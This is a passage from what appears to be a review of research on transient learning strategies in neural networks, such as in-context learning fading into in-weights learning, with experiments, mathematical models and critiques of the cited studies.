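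These swaps show where the two strategies differ, but not how one affects the learning of the other. Tests on saved checkpoints can also mislead about how a step is learned, as Singh and colleagues showed in 2024. When they supplied the matching half of the induction circuit only to saved checkpoints of an ordinary run, the copying half seemed to appear abruptly, whereas it had developed smoothly in their clamping experiment. In the ordinary run, copying was delayed until the other parts of the circuit formed.

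### Supplying Layer 2 during training

To test whether CIWL helps ICL form, Singh and colleagues created data on which only ICL works. They reassigned the labels at random in every sequence, so there was nothing to memorize. They also created data on which only CIWL works, where the correct label is always present but never beside a drawing of the query's character. Both work on the ordinary training data.

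They then ran three kinds of experiment. In the first two, they copied Layer 2 and the output weights from a trained network into another network, froze them, and trained the rest on ICL-only data. The copied weights came from either an ordinary network at the end of training or a network trained on CIWL-only data. In the third, they took the whole network from the CIWL-only run and continued training it on ordinary data, with nothing frozen.

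| Starting point | Training data | What happened to ICL |
|---|---|---|
| New network | ICL-only | Stalled on a long plateau |
| Layer 2 and output weights from the end of an ordinary run | ICL-only | Formed quickly |
| The same parts from a CIWL-only run, after 9.8 to 31.5 million sequences | ICL-only | Formed |
| The same parts from earlier or later in that run | ICL-only | Did not form |
| Whole network from early in the CIWL-only run | Ordinary | Appeared, then faded |
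| Whole network from late in the CIWL-only run | Ordinary | Did not appear |

The most surprising of these results is that ICL is easier to learn when it is not the only option. On ordinary data, ICL emerges quickly even though the network could do without it, but on data where nothing else works, the network stalls and keeps guessing between the two labels in the input.

The 2024 clamping experiments suggest why. Singh and colleagues found that more characters made matching harder to learn, while more labels made copying harder to learn. Their two-layer network learned ICL-only data without help when there were 50 characters and 5 labels. With 12,800 characters, both matching and copying are likely to be much slower to learn. A Layer 2 trained for CIWL can already do both, so the new network only has to learn the previous-token head. The 2025 experiments did not supply matching and copying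 separately, so it is unclear which matters more.

The CIWL-only run provides a cleaner test than the ordinary run, whose Layer 2 had already taken part in ICL. The transplant from the ordinary run might have worked because of what was left from that earlier phase. Layer 2 of the CIWL-only run had never been useful for ICL, but checkpoints from between 9.8 and 31.5 million sequences still allowed ICL to form. Singh and colleagues found the limits of this window by repeatedly testing checkpoints between one that worked and one that did not.

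Before the window opens, Layer 2 has presumably not learned enough to be useful. The researchers think it later becomes too specialized for CIWL. This is plausible, but a transplant can also fail because the new network cannot use the layer in the form it receives. In 2024, Singh and colleagues froze a fully trained Layer 1 and trained the rest of the network with it in place. Learning was much faster if the frozen layer came from a network with the same initial weights, probably because layers pass information through particular directions in the residual stream, and these directions can differ between networks that compute the same thing.

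Age alone doesn't explain the late failures, because Layer 2 from an ordinary network that had already settled on CIWL still worked. It may have worked because a period of ICL keeps Layer 2 more general. During that period, Layer 2 has to recognize X from whichever drawing is in the input, not only from a fixed internal version of X. Testing this would require late Layer 2 weights from an otherwise ordinary run in which the researchers prevented ICL.

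The experiments with whole networks show that CIWL can also prevent ICL from forming. Once CIWL had fully formed, switching to ordinary data did not produce ICL, even though those data normally do. CIWL already solved the task, so ICL could hardly lower the loss. BERT showed a similar pattern when syntactic attention was suppressed long enough for another strategy to become established first. The same competition may explain why ICL never appeared when Singh and colleagues trained on only 1,600 characters with five drawings each. With so little to memorize, CIWL may form too fast.

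### The lasting strategy helps the transient one

CIWL, the slow strategy that lasts, helps ICL, the fast one that disappears. This is the opposite of scaffolding, where a temporary structure helps a lasting one. Someone who saw only the checkpoints would probably guess that ICL helps CIWL, because ICL dominates first and CIWL follows in the same heads.

Singh and colleagues call the effect "backwards hysteresis" because a later strategy influences an earlier one. The cause still precedes the effect, since the training signal for CIWL is present from the start and helps build Layer 2 early, even though CIWL only dominates late. Besides Layer 2, ICL needs only a previous-token head, so it can use that layer before CIWL is complete.

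The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition *coopetition*, a term from game theory. ICL and CIWL cooperate in Layer 2, which both use, but compete in Layer 1, where a head cannot attend fully to both the previous token and the current one. In the researchers' account, ICL appears temporarily if it lowers the loss, if its parts lie close to the path toward CIWL, and if CIWL forms slowly enough to give ICL time to develop. A model with only four vectors reproduces this pattern. Guided by this account, the researchers made ICL last by making the matching drawing in the input identical to the query.

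The transplants from the CIWL-only run are strong evidence that a Layer 2 built entirely for CIWL can speed up ICL. It is less certain how much CIWL contributes in an ordinary run, where both strategies push training toward the same Layer 2 and ICL might drive a good part of its formation. The stall on ICL-only data suggests that ICL could not form Layer 2 quickly alone, but those data also allow every label to go with every character, so the network has to copy labels in many more combinations than it does with ordinary data.

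The abstract's claim that only CIWL can enable ICL in this setup is too strong. The paper's ICL-only experiment shows that ICL takes much longer to form without CIWL, but not that it is impossible.

### Whether ICL helps CIWL in return

ICL would be a true scaffold if it also helped CIWL form, because ICL later disappears. CIWL can clearly form without ICL. It does so on CIWL-only data, where ICL is useless, and in a one-layer network, which cannot build this kind of induction circuit.

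Those two results don't show whether ICL speeds up CIWL on ordinary data, or whether a two-layer network trained on such data must develop ICL first. In an appendix to the 2025 paper, Singh and colleagues tested this by preventing the Layer 1 heads from attending to the previous token throughout training, changing nothing else. ICL never emerged, but CIWL followed nearly the same curve as in the ordinary run.

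ICL therefore looks like a by-product with respect to CIWL. The only sign that it holds CIWL back is a brief rise in the loss on the CIWL test while ICL is forming. The competition seems largely one-sided, because fully formed CIWL stops ICL from developing but is barely slowed by it.

This suppression experiment is unusually precise because blocking one attention pattern acts directly on the previous-token step, whereas the penalty on syntactic attention in BERT also discouraged attention to nearby words in general. The experiment compared only the networks' behavior, so it does not show whether ICL leaves a lasting trace in Layer 2. It also tests only one kind of help, for one later strategy, in a two-layer network.

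A related experiment again shows that ablation and suppression can give different results. In the main run, Layer 1 heads 1, 4 and 7 acted as the previous-token heads. Ablating them at checkpoints near the peak of ICL reduced accuracy on the ICL test to chance. The researchers then retrained the network from the same initial weights with these three heads switched off from the start. Other heads took over the role, and ICL still formed, though slightly later, and then faded a little more slowly. This also counts against the idea that ICL appears only because the random initial weights happen to contain most of the circuit already.

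### How far the result extends

Training followed a similar course across several random seeds, although the initial weights affected the timing. The two-layer network developed ICL when it learned its own representation of each position in the input, but not with two other standard ways of encoding position. Singh and colleagues suspect that those encodings make a previous-token head too hard to learn in a network this small. The main result held when they added feed-forward layers. But with 12,800 characters and only five drawings of each, ICL faded and then came back, so a strategy that has disappeared by one checkpoint may return later.

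The transience of ICL does not depend on this circuit. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reproduces it on an artificial classification task in a model with a single layer of attention. That model has no earlier layer whose heads could switch from the previous token to the current one. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that the statistics of the data affect the competition between ICL and IWL in a class of attention-only transformers.

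*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains transience as a form of underfitting rather than a result of competition between circuits. Its theory concerns models that learn from a finite set of training tasks and can either memorize those tasks or find a general solution. The general solution is approximately the memorizing solution without its more complex terms. A model that will eventually memorize the tasks learns the simpler terms first, so it generalizes for a while, then loses this ability as it fits the training tasks more exactly.

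That view, in which ICL is an unfinished form of the strategy that replaces it, doesn't fit the Omniglot network well. If ICL were incomplete CIWL, blocking ICL should have delayed CIWL, but it had little effect. The two strategies also use different attention patterns in Layer 1. The underfitting account may still be right for the tasks it covers, in which case transience has more than one cause.

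### A built-in helper in a spiking network

None of these experiments produced a part that helps a network learn and becomes unnecessary afterward. Keskin (2026), in *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, reports a closer case in a brain-inspired simulation. Von Economo neurons are large, fast-projecting cells found mainly in two regions of the human cortex involved in social behavior. One form of dementia destroys them early, and some studies have found fewer of them in autistic people. Keskin asks whether such cells might be needed more for learning a skill than for performing it.

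The simulation is a *spiking* network, whose units send brief pulses when their accumulated input passes a threshold. Its main circuit has 2,000 ordinary, interconnected units. Another 40 units, which represent the Von Economo neurons, receive the input directly and send their pulses straight to the output, bypassing the main circuit. The task is to tell busy patterns of pulses from quiet ones. It isn't a social task, despite the paper's title, and Keskin doesn't claim to model social cognition.

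Keskin trained 50 pairs of networks from matched initial weights, with one network in each pair having the 40 units and the other lacking them. Of the networks with the units, 49 learned the task, compared with 35 of those without. The networks that succeeded without the units were about as accurate as those with them (98.6 against 99.0 percent), so the units affected whether a network learned the task but had little effect on its final accuracy.

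Keskin then switched off the 40 units in 20 networks that had already learned the task. Accuracy did not change in 16 of them, fell by between 0.7 and 2.1 percentage points in three, and fell from 98.9 to 62.0 percent in one. In most of the networks, then, the units helped with learning but were not needed afterward.

The first of these findings is less certain than the totals suggest. Two of the first 25 networks without the units failed, which means 13 of the other 25 did. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 500 times. In a separate experiment, Keskin removed the units before training began and none of 13 networks failed, which would happen only about once in 100 times if the true failure rate were 30 percent. Keskin describes this result as consistent with the 30 percent rate, but it is better read as a sign that the rate is uncertain and may have differed between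 batches.

The same experiment removed the units at later points in training. Two of 13 networks failed when the units were removed after 5 passes through the data, one of 12 failed when they were removed after 10, and one of 12 when they were removed after 25. Keskin concludes that the main circuit comes to depend on the units during this period. These numbers are too small to establish a sensitive period, but the idea is reasonable and one network supports it. That network learned without the units when they were missing from the start, but failed when it lost them after 5 passes.

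It is also unclear why the units help. According to Keskin, they give the training signal a route around the main circuit, where it might fade or become unstable. If so, training signals in the main circuit should be weaker without the units, but the measured signals were stronger. Keskin also did not test a plain connection from input to output with the same number of weights. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from having any shortcut, much like the skip connections that make deep image networks easier to train.

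Even if the effect holds up, the 40 units differ from an emergent scaffold in how they arise and how they end. Keskin put the units and their connections in place before training, so the simulation cannot show that a network would form such a structure by itself. This does make suppression simple, since the units can be left out without adding a penalty or changing the data. Training also never dismantles the units. They may still contribute in the finished networks, with the main circuit able to compensate if they are removed. That would be redundancy, as with the extra induction heads in a two-layer transformer, rather than the loss of a role during training.

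## Mathematical accounts of why a structure appears and fades

A theory of transience has to explain why a network first learns a strategy it later drops, and why it drops that strategy even though it works. In most existing theories, the network drops the early strategy because the later one eventually reaches a lower loss. The theories differ on why the early strategy comes first and on whether either strategy helps the other.

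### Four vectors, two of them shared

Singh and colleagues condensed their account of ICL and CIWL into a model with no transformer in it. Four vectors, a, b, c and d, start at random values, and gradient descent moves them toward fixed targets, marked with a star. ICL works when a, b and c are right, and CIWL works when d, b and c are right. The shared vectors b and c stand for Layer 2 of the Omniglot network, and a and d stand for the two competing uses of Layer 1. The loss is

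$$L = (E_{ICL} + \mu)\,E_{CIWL} + \alpha\,\lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2$$

$$E_{ICL} = \lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2, \qquad E_{CIWL} = \lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2$$

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and the double bars with a 2 mean the sum of the squared results. The loss multiplies the two errors, so either strategy can lower it alone. The constant μ is a penalty that remains when the network relies only on ICL, so CIWL is better in the long run. The last term adds competition between the strategies because it is zero only if a or d is zero. The need for several parts at once produces a long plateau at the start, as in the induction circuit.

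In the published simulation, a, b and c have 20 entries each, d has 160, and μ and α are both 0.1. Singh and colleagues scale each squared norm by the number of entries it covers. Each entry of d therefore gets about an eighth of the gradient that an entry of a gets, which makes CIWL the slower strategy.

A small example shows why ICL fades. Suppose that all targets have length 1 and that b and c are already right.

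| a | d | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | (1 + 0.1) × 1 + 0 = 1.1 |
| learned | absent | (0 + 0.1) × 1 + 0 = 0.1 |
| absent | learned | (1 + 0.1) × 0 + 0 = 0 |
| learned | learned | (0 + 0.1) × 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |

Learning a removes most of the loss, and a is fast, so ICL comes first. At that point the network might seem stuck, because adding a complete d leaves the loss at 0.1. But d grows gradually. If a is complete and d has reached a fraction $t$ of its target, the loss is

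$$L = \mu(1-t)^2 + \alpha t^2$$

When μ is 0.1, the loss falls from 0.1 at $t = 0$ to 0.082 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.05 at $t = 0.5$. Once d is half grown, shrinking a to 91 percent of its target lowers the loss slightly more, which allows further growth in d to lower it again. This continues until a has disappeared and d is complete. When μ is 0, the loss is already zero once a is complete, and any growth in d raises it, so ICL stays.

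The simulations match this account. Over 12 random seeds, ICL usually appeared and then faded, although some runs never left the first plateau. In 12 runs with μ set to 0, ICL appeared and did not fade. The model also reproduced the brief rise in CIWL's loss while ICL forms, which Singh and colleagues noticed in the transformer only after seeing it in the model.

These results show that sharing, competition and a small long-run advantage are enough to produce transience, but not that a transformer works this way, because Singh and colleagues built all three into the loss. The published simulations also share b and c throughout. Giving each strategy its own copies would show how much the sharing speeds up ICL.

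The model predicts that blocking ICL should make CIWL emerge earlier, but in the transformer, blocking ICL left the CIWL curve almost unchanged. Blocking ICL in the model means holding a at zero throughout training. The first bracket of the loss then stays at 1.1 when b and c are right, instead of falling to 0.1, so the gradient on d is 11 times as large as it would be with ICL in place. Either the model exaggerates how much ICL slows CIWL, or the stronger gradient speeds up CIWL about as much as losing ICL's help in training Layer 2 slows it down.

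### From ridge regression to a list of known tasks

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem for which both strategies have exact formulas. Each sequence contains 16 pairs of an input $x$, a list of eight random numbers, and an output $y$, a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The eight weights, called the task, stay the same within a sequence. To predict the next output, the network has to work out the task from the earlier pairs. Training uses a fixed list of $M$ tasks, drawn beforehand from a normal distribution.

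*Ridge regression* ignores the list. It looks for the task that fits the pairs seen so far while keeping the weights small:

$$\hat t_{ridge} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

$X$ and $Y$ hold the inputs and outputs so far, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The specialized predictor, *discrete minimum mean squared error* (dMMSE), averages the $M$ training tasks and gives more weight to those that fit better:

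$$\hat t_{dMMSE} = \frac{\sum_m q_m t_m}{\sum_m q_m}, \qquad q_m = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m^\top x_j)^2\right)$$

In a version with a single input number and a noise variance of 0.125, the two training tasks have slopes of 1 and 3. After one pair, $x = 1$ and $y = 1.6$, ridge regression estimates a slope of 1.42, while dMMSE estimates 1.00 because a slope of 3 fits so badly. dMMSE is almost exactly right if the sequence comes from a training task, but ridge is closer if it comes from a new task with a slope of 1.5. Both predictors learn from the context, so when ridge fades, the network still learns in context but loses its ability to handle new tasks.

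Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps, using between 1 and 32,768 tasks. With up to 128 tasks, the networks ended close to dMMSE, and with 362 or more they ended close to ridge. With 16 to 128 tasks, they approached ridge and then moved away from it, so the loss on new tasks fell and then rose. This loss was lowest at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks and step 14,700 with 128. The researchers used no weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, so this kind of fading does not require it.

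They also compared the outputs of all checkpoints on the same 512 sequences and plotted the two main directions of variation. The paths of the intermediate networks bend toward ridge before turning to dMMSE. These two directions account for only 27.5 percent of the variation, and random drift can produce similar curves, so the loss on new tasks is better evidence.

### Loss against complexity

To explain the detour, Carroll and colleagues use a result from Bayesian statistics. Suppose that one picks a network's weights at random, favoring those that explain $n$ training samples well. The probability of landing near a particular solution $u$ depends on its *free energy*, and lower values are more probable:

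$$F_n(u) \approx n\,\ell(u) + \lambda(u)\log n$$

Here $\ell(u)$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda(u)$ is its *local learning coefficient* (LLC). The LLC measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, the LLC equals half the number of weights. It is lower when the weights can change in many directions without raising the loss. A simple solution has a low LLC and occupies more of the space of possible weights.

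The loss term grows faster with $n$ than the complexity term. A simple solution can therefore be more probable at first and a more accurate one later. The change comes when

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\lambda_{dMMSE} - \lambda_{ridge}}{\ell_{ridge} - \ell_{dMMSE}}$$

For example, if dMMSE had an LLC 100 higher and a loss 0.01 lower, the change would come at about 117,000 samples. If its loss were only 0.005 lower, the change would come at about 248,000.

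The number of tasks affects both differences. A short list is easy to store and gives dMMSE a large advantage in loss, so the model should learn dMMSE directly. A longer list is harder to store, and the advantage is smaller because the tasks on it increasingly resemble the whole distribution, so the model should learn ridge first and then switch to dMMSE. With a very long list, training should end before the switch happens.

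To test this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of a trained network with weights $w^*$ by sampling other weights $w$ nearby and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

The constant $n\beta$ was set to 30. dMMSE's advantage in loss shrank as the number of tasks grew, as the account requires. For networks that ended as dMMSE, the LLC rose with the number of tasks and passed that of the ridge networks at about the number where transience began.

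The evidence only partly supports this account. The LLC of the dMMSE networks stopped rising once the list exceeded 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks followed dMMSE only approximately. The LLC figure for ridge comes from networks trained on very many tasks, not from the brief ridge stage itself. When Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout training, it spiked near the turning point for some of the shorter lists, as the account predicts, but the spike was weaker or absent for longer lists.

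The formula also implies that ridge should always disappear eventually, yet with 362 or more tasks it never did. Carroll and colleagues reach no conclusion about why. The networks may have lacked the capacity to store the list of tasks or the time to learn it, or they may have become too rigid to change. Or gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian rule.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn a similar trade-off into numerical predictions. They treat a network's output as a mixture of a memorizing and a generalizing predictor. The log-odds of the memorizing one after $T$ training steps are

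$$\eta = g\,T^{1-p}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,\left(K_{mem}^{\,q} - K_{gen}^{\,q}\right)$$

$\Delta L$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss. $K$ is the complexity of each predictor, estimated as the smallest size standard compression programs can reduce its code and data to. The memorizing predictor's complexity, $K_{mem}$, grows with the number of tasks because its data include the task list.

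Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only $g$, $p$ and $q$, and could then predict the outputs of transformers in three settings, including for training lengths and numbers of tasks they had not used in the fit. On linear regression, the mean $R^2$ was 0.97. They also correctly predicted that the time until generalization fades grows faster than the number of tasks, although the last two networks they measured took longer than predicted.

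These fits are impressive, but they are fits to outputs, which could show the same mixture if the generalizing mechanism had helped to build the memorizing one. In both versions of the trade-off, the two solutions compete and share no parts, and the early one fades because the later one's lower loss has come to outweigh its added complexity. Carroll and colleagues did not prevent ridge from forming, so we can't tell from their experiments whether passing through it speeds up the formation of dMMSE, slows it down or makes no difference.

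### Which strategy is faster

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics governs the transition from memorization to generalization*, explain the order in which copying and memorization appear by how fast the network learns each one. Their network has one attention layer followed by a feed-forward part, and it assigns each item one of two labels. The same item appears with its label among the $N$ examples in the input, so the network can either copy that label or memorize the labels of all $K$ training items.

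In their simplified model, attention does all the copying, the feed-forward part does all the memorizing, and the network adds the two scores. Attention has only two adjustable numbers. One, $\beta$, sets how sharply the query picks out its match, and the other, $w$, sets how much the label found there counts. Early in training they change at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}$$

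where $c_1$ is the average probability that the memorizing part still gives to the wrong label, and $c_2$ is between 0 and 1. As memorization improves, $c_1$ shrinks and ICL learns more slowly. If memorization finishes first, ICL never forms.

The time needed to learn ICL is proportional to $N$, and Nguyen and Reddy found that the time needed to memorize $K$ items grows as $K^{0.7}$. The number of items above which the network learns ICL before it memorizes them should therefore grow as $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$. In the full one-layer transformer, the measured exponent was 1.41. Near the threshold, some random seeds produced ICL and others produced none, with very few intermediate cases.

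Once ICL has formed, it slows memorization by a factor of about $e^{w}$, or roughly 150 when $w$ is 5. ICL then fades only if a penalty keeps pulling $w$ down while memorization slowly takes over. Without the penalty, $w$ keeps growing and ICL stays. A weight penalty can't be the whole explanation of transience, because the networks Carroll and colleagues trained moved away from ridge regression without one.

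Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) describe the competition in more detail in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of *Markov chains*, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A network can predict the next state by counting what follows each state in the current sequence, which works for any chain, or by recognizing which training chain produced the sequence. Each approach also has a cruder version that uses only the overall frequency of the states. With 64 chains, the network first switched from using overall frequencies to counting what follows each state, and after about 1,000 steps it slowly shifted to recognizing the chains.

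The training loss barely showed this last change. But when Park and colleagues fitted the network's outputs on training chains as a mixture of the four methods, the mixture predicted how well the network would do on new chains. They attribute the fading to recognition having a lower loss on the training chains. This explanation accounts for the end of the process better than the beginning.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) used the same task to separate the effects of speed and capacity. With fewer than about 94 chains, their networks memorized before an induction head could form. To check that speed was the reason, the researchers reduced the gradient on previous-state attention in the first layer without changing the network's computation. This slowed the formation of the induction head and roughly doubled the threshold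 number of chains. Supplying the current chain's identity to a later part of the network sped up memorization and raised the threshold tenfold.

Above the threshold, the induction head formed first and later gave way to memorization. The time this took grew roughly as $(7{,}000 - K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains, so it should be about four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000. By extrapolation, networks trained on more than 7,000 chains would never switch. Gibson and colleagues trace this limit mainly to the part of the network that turns a recognized chain into predictions. The strategy that is learned faster therefore appears first, and the other replaces it only if the network has enough capacity.

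The two pair-based strategies also both use previous-state attention in the first layer. They differ in the second layer, which attends to matches under induction and averages over the whole sequence under memorization. Memorization could thus reuse the first layer formed during the induction phase, whereas in the Omniglot network the second layer stayed the same. But memorization doesn't require an earlier induction phase, because the same four phases appeared in sufficiently wide networks whose second layer could only average and so couldn't form an induction head.

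### Simple habits that lead toward induction

Theories of how ICL starts describe something closer to a scaffold than theories of how it fades do. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the label that appears more often in the input is slightly more likely to be correct, because the matching example is included in the count. A network that guesses the majority label therefore does slightly better than chance. This requires the network to make $w$ positive, which then makes $\beta$ grow and shifts the network from guessing the majority label to copying the matching example's label.

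Nguyen and Reddy removed this advantage by giving every input exactly 50 examples of each label. With this early habit suppressed, many networks never developed ICL, and the number of items needed for it rose sharply. But balancing the labels also makes another solution possible. Among the 99 examples that do not match, the wrong label now has a majority of one, so a network can gain slightly by attending away from the match and reversing the answer. Some of the failures may come from this other solution rather than from the loss of the early habit.

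Gibson and colleagues derive a similar effect for Markov chains. They reduced the transformer to a few parameters and wrote its prediction as a weighted average of several routes. On one route, whatever the first layer attends to goes straight to the output. Before the induction head forms, the network predicts from overall frequencies, and this direct route has a weight of one third. The strength of previous-state attention, $\delta$, then grows at the rate

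$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}$$

where $N$ is the length of the sequence and $F_1$, about 0.08 here, measures how much likelier than chance a chain is to return to the state before the current one. The direct route gains from this tendency if the first layer attends to the previous state. Induction needs the same attention pattern for a different reason. The finished induction head does not use the direct route, so in this small model the route fits the definition of a scaffold.

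To test the derivation, the researchers replaced the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random draw, which removes the tendency to return. Previous-state attention then started more slowly, growing in proportion to $t^2$ instead of $t$. The induction head still formed, because the second layer's matching also strengthens previous-state attention, so the tendency to return helped but was not essential. Because the experiment changed the data, it doesn't isolate the effect of the route. The theory also does not cover some common optimizers and ways of encoding position.

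### Where the predictions differ

Three of these accounts make different predictions that researchers can test experimentally. The table covers the case where the early strategy generalizes and the later one relies on memory.

| Experiment | Shared vectors | Independent circuits | Loss against complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the later strategy impossible to learn | Early strategy forms later | Early strategy forms at least as soon | Early strategy forms on time and stays |
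| Train without a penalty on weights | Early strategy fades | Early strategy stays | Early strategy fades |
| Block the early strategy | Later one probably comes sooner | Later one comes sooner | Later one comes sooner |

The first experiment has given opposite results in different networks. In the Omniglot network, ICL stalled when the data left nothing to memorize. In the Markov networks, the induction head took about the same time to form for any number of chains above the threshold, even though more chains made memorization much harder. If memorization had been helping, more chains should have delayed the head. This difference is consistent with the architectures, since ICL in the Omniglot network can use a layer that CIWL also trains. Help from a later strategy therefore seems to depend on which parts the strategies share, and no single account is likely to cover every network.

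Very long training would test the accounts of fading. According to Gibson and colleagues, a network trained on more chains than it can store will generalize indefinitely. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their networks kept drifting slowly toward memorization even with many tasks, and they expect this to continue as long as memorizing gives a noticeably lower loss. Training networks of different widths on the same large number of tasks would help decide between these views, because a capacity limit should change with width.

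Blocking the early strategy is the most direct test of whether it is a scaffold. If ridge regression or the induction head helps to build the strategy that replaces it, blocking it should delay the replacement. Only the shared-vector model allows this delay, because in that model the early strategy also trains b and c. In the one clear measurement so far, from the Omniglot network, blocking the early strategy barely changed when the later one formed.

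## Which regularization and data keep or remove an early structure

Researchers can change how strongly training favors an early strategy, without blocking it, by penalizing large weights or changing the data. These experiments mainly show why a structure stays or fades, though a few also provide evidence on whether it helped a later one form.

### Penalizing large weights

L2 regularization adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, multiplied by a strength λ:

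$$L_{total} = L_{data} + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

*Weight decay*, a closely related method, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Both methods discourage any solution that needs large weights, whereas the penalty on syntactic attention in BERT targets a particular mechanism.

In 2023, Singh and colleagues applied L2 regularization to their 12-layer Omniglot network. They penalized all weights except the batch-normalization parameters, which rescale activity in the image-processing part, and trained two seeds per setting for up to 50 million steps. Raising the regularization strength λ slowed the decline of ICL. When λ was high enough, ICL stayed level for as long as they trained, and IWL rose slightly and then faded instead.

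ICL faded again when the penalty's strength exceeded 0.0001, but IWL did not replace it, and the training loss leveled off at a higher value. A penalty this strong apparently keeps the network from maintaining either strategy.

The researchers conclude that ICL needs smaller weights than IWL. This is plausible because one matching mechanism can copy any label, while recall needs separate storage for each of 1,600 characters. But they inferred this from which strategy survived and did not measure the size of each strategy's weights.

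They also penalized one part of the network at a time. ICL still faded when they penalized only the attention layers, but it lasted better when they penalized only the feed-forward layers or only the image-processing part. Other research suggests that feed-forward layers store much of what a transformer memorizes, so penalizing them discourages recall but not copying. These results support the view that ICL fades because IWL displaces it. They may not apply to the two-layer network of 2025, which has no feed-forward layers and memorizes labels in its attention heads.

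### Resetting the embeddings

The ICL test in these experiments gives new labels to characters that the network knows from training. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2025) studied *structural ICL*, a more demanding ability that also works on tokens the model has never seen. For example, the position of "gluck" in "the gluck is wug" is enough to show that it is a noun. The researchers test for this ability by replacing a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the input, with random numbers.

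Structural ICL also fades. One test used a simple classifier trained to tell nouns from adjectives by the activity in layer 7 of three public BERT models. Its accuracy on random tokens rose sharply early in the models' training and then fell to chance. Another test used syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", which Pythia-1.4B had to complete. With an unseen token as X, accuracy rose early and then fell below chance, while accuracy with ordinary letters became nearly perfect.

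To look for a way to keep structural in-context learning (ICL) from vanishing, researchers trained a six-layer BERT-style model on artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The model had to work out whether a word was a noun or an adjective and then produce a matching pattern of words. Because 10 percent of the words could be either, a model that memorized each word's class could reach at most 95 percent accuracy, while one that used position could reach 100 percent. Structural ICL appeared and then vanished whether words were equally common or a few dominated, and even when half the words were ambiguous. Raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 made little or no difference.

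*Active forgetting* did preserve the early structure. This method, which other researchers had introduced to help models learn new languages, resets the whole embedding table to new random values at regular intervals, here every 1,000 steps. Each reset erases what the model has stored in the embeddings, so the model has to rely on position. Accuracy on unseen tokens became nearly perfect for every word distribution tested, but the model lost the ability to use memorized classes.

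*Temporary forgetting* stops the resets after a chosen number of steps, so that both strategies can coexist: the model recalls the classes of frequent words and uses position for rare and unseen ones. Anand and colleagues kept up to almost 90 percent of the usual preference for memorized classes on frequent words, while the model still relied on context for rare words. When the resets stopped too early, structural ICL survived in some runs and failed in others, with few intermediate results. The best stopping point depends on how unequal the word frequencies are, and the researchers had to find it by trial and error.

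An analysis of the embeddings suggests why temporary forgetting works. In ordinary training, nouns and adjectives form separate clusters, far from the random values of an unseen token. Structural ICL vanished just as these clusters began to reveal a word's class. After temporary forgetting, only the frequent words form clusters. Rare words stay close to their random starting values, so the rest of the network still has to handle nearly random embeddings. However, the ability transfers poorly to random values from a different distribution than the one used for the resets.

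A separate question is whether structural ICL helps a model memorize word classes. In the BERT checkpoints, grammatical information can be read first from later layers, which draw on context, and then from progressively earlier ones. Context may supply the classes first and the embeddings then absorb them, or the embeddings may learn the classes independently and more slowly. Anand and colleagues did not suppress structural ICL to test which explanation is right.

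### Using the same drawing twice

Changing the data can also remove the reason for ICL to fade. In the Omniglot task, ICL has to match the query with a different drawing of the same character, while CIWL matches it with something fixed in the weights. In 2025, Singh and colleagues suspected that this variation between drawings leaves ICL with a slightly higher loss, which the parameter μ represents in their four-vector model, so they made the matching drawing in the input identical to the query. Each character still had 20 drawings, so memorizing the labels was no easier.

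ICL then lasted in the two-layer network, where accuracy on the Flip test approached 100 percent and stayed there. In a repeat of the experiment with the 12-layer network, where all three matching drawings were identical to the query, ICL showed no sign of declining. This evidence is weaker because ICL fades so slowly in the larger network that the ordinary run had not fully lost it by the end of the comparison either.

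Other changes to the data only postponed the decline. In 2023, Singh and colleagues compared two collections of 256,000 drawings each. ICL peaked higher and faded more slowly with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each than with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each. They also made the frequency of the character of rank $r$ proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$. When α was 1, ICL peaked much later and then declined slowly. When α was 2, it never appeared, because a few very common characters made up most of the data and recall was enough. They suggest that language's large vocabulary and unequal word frequencies may explain why nobody had reported this kind of fading in large language models.

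### Stable tasks and reliable prompts

In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) varied the data's *stability*, which is how much the correct answers stay the same from one training step to the next, and its *cue reliability*, which is how well the examples in the prompt reveal those answers. The idea comes from biology. Water fleas, for example, grow a protective helmet only when they detect predators. This flexibility is useful when conditions change and the warning signs are reliable, but a fixed trait can do as well in a constant environment.

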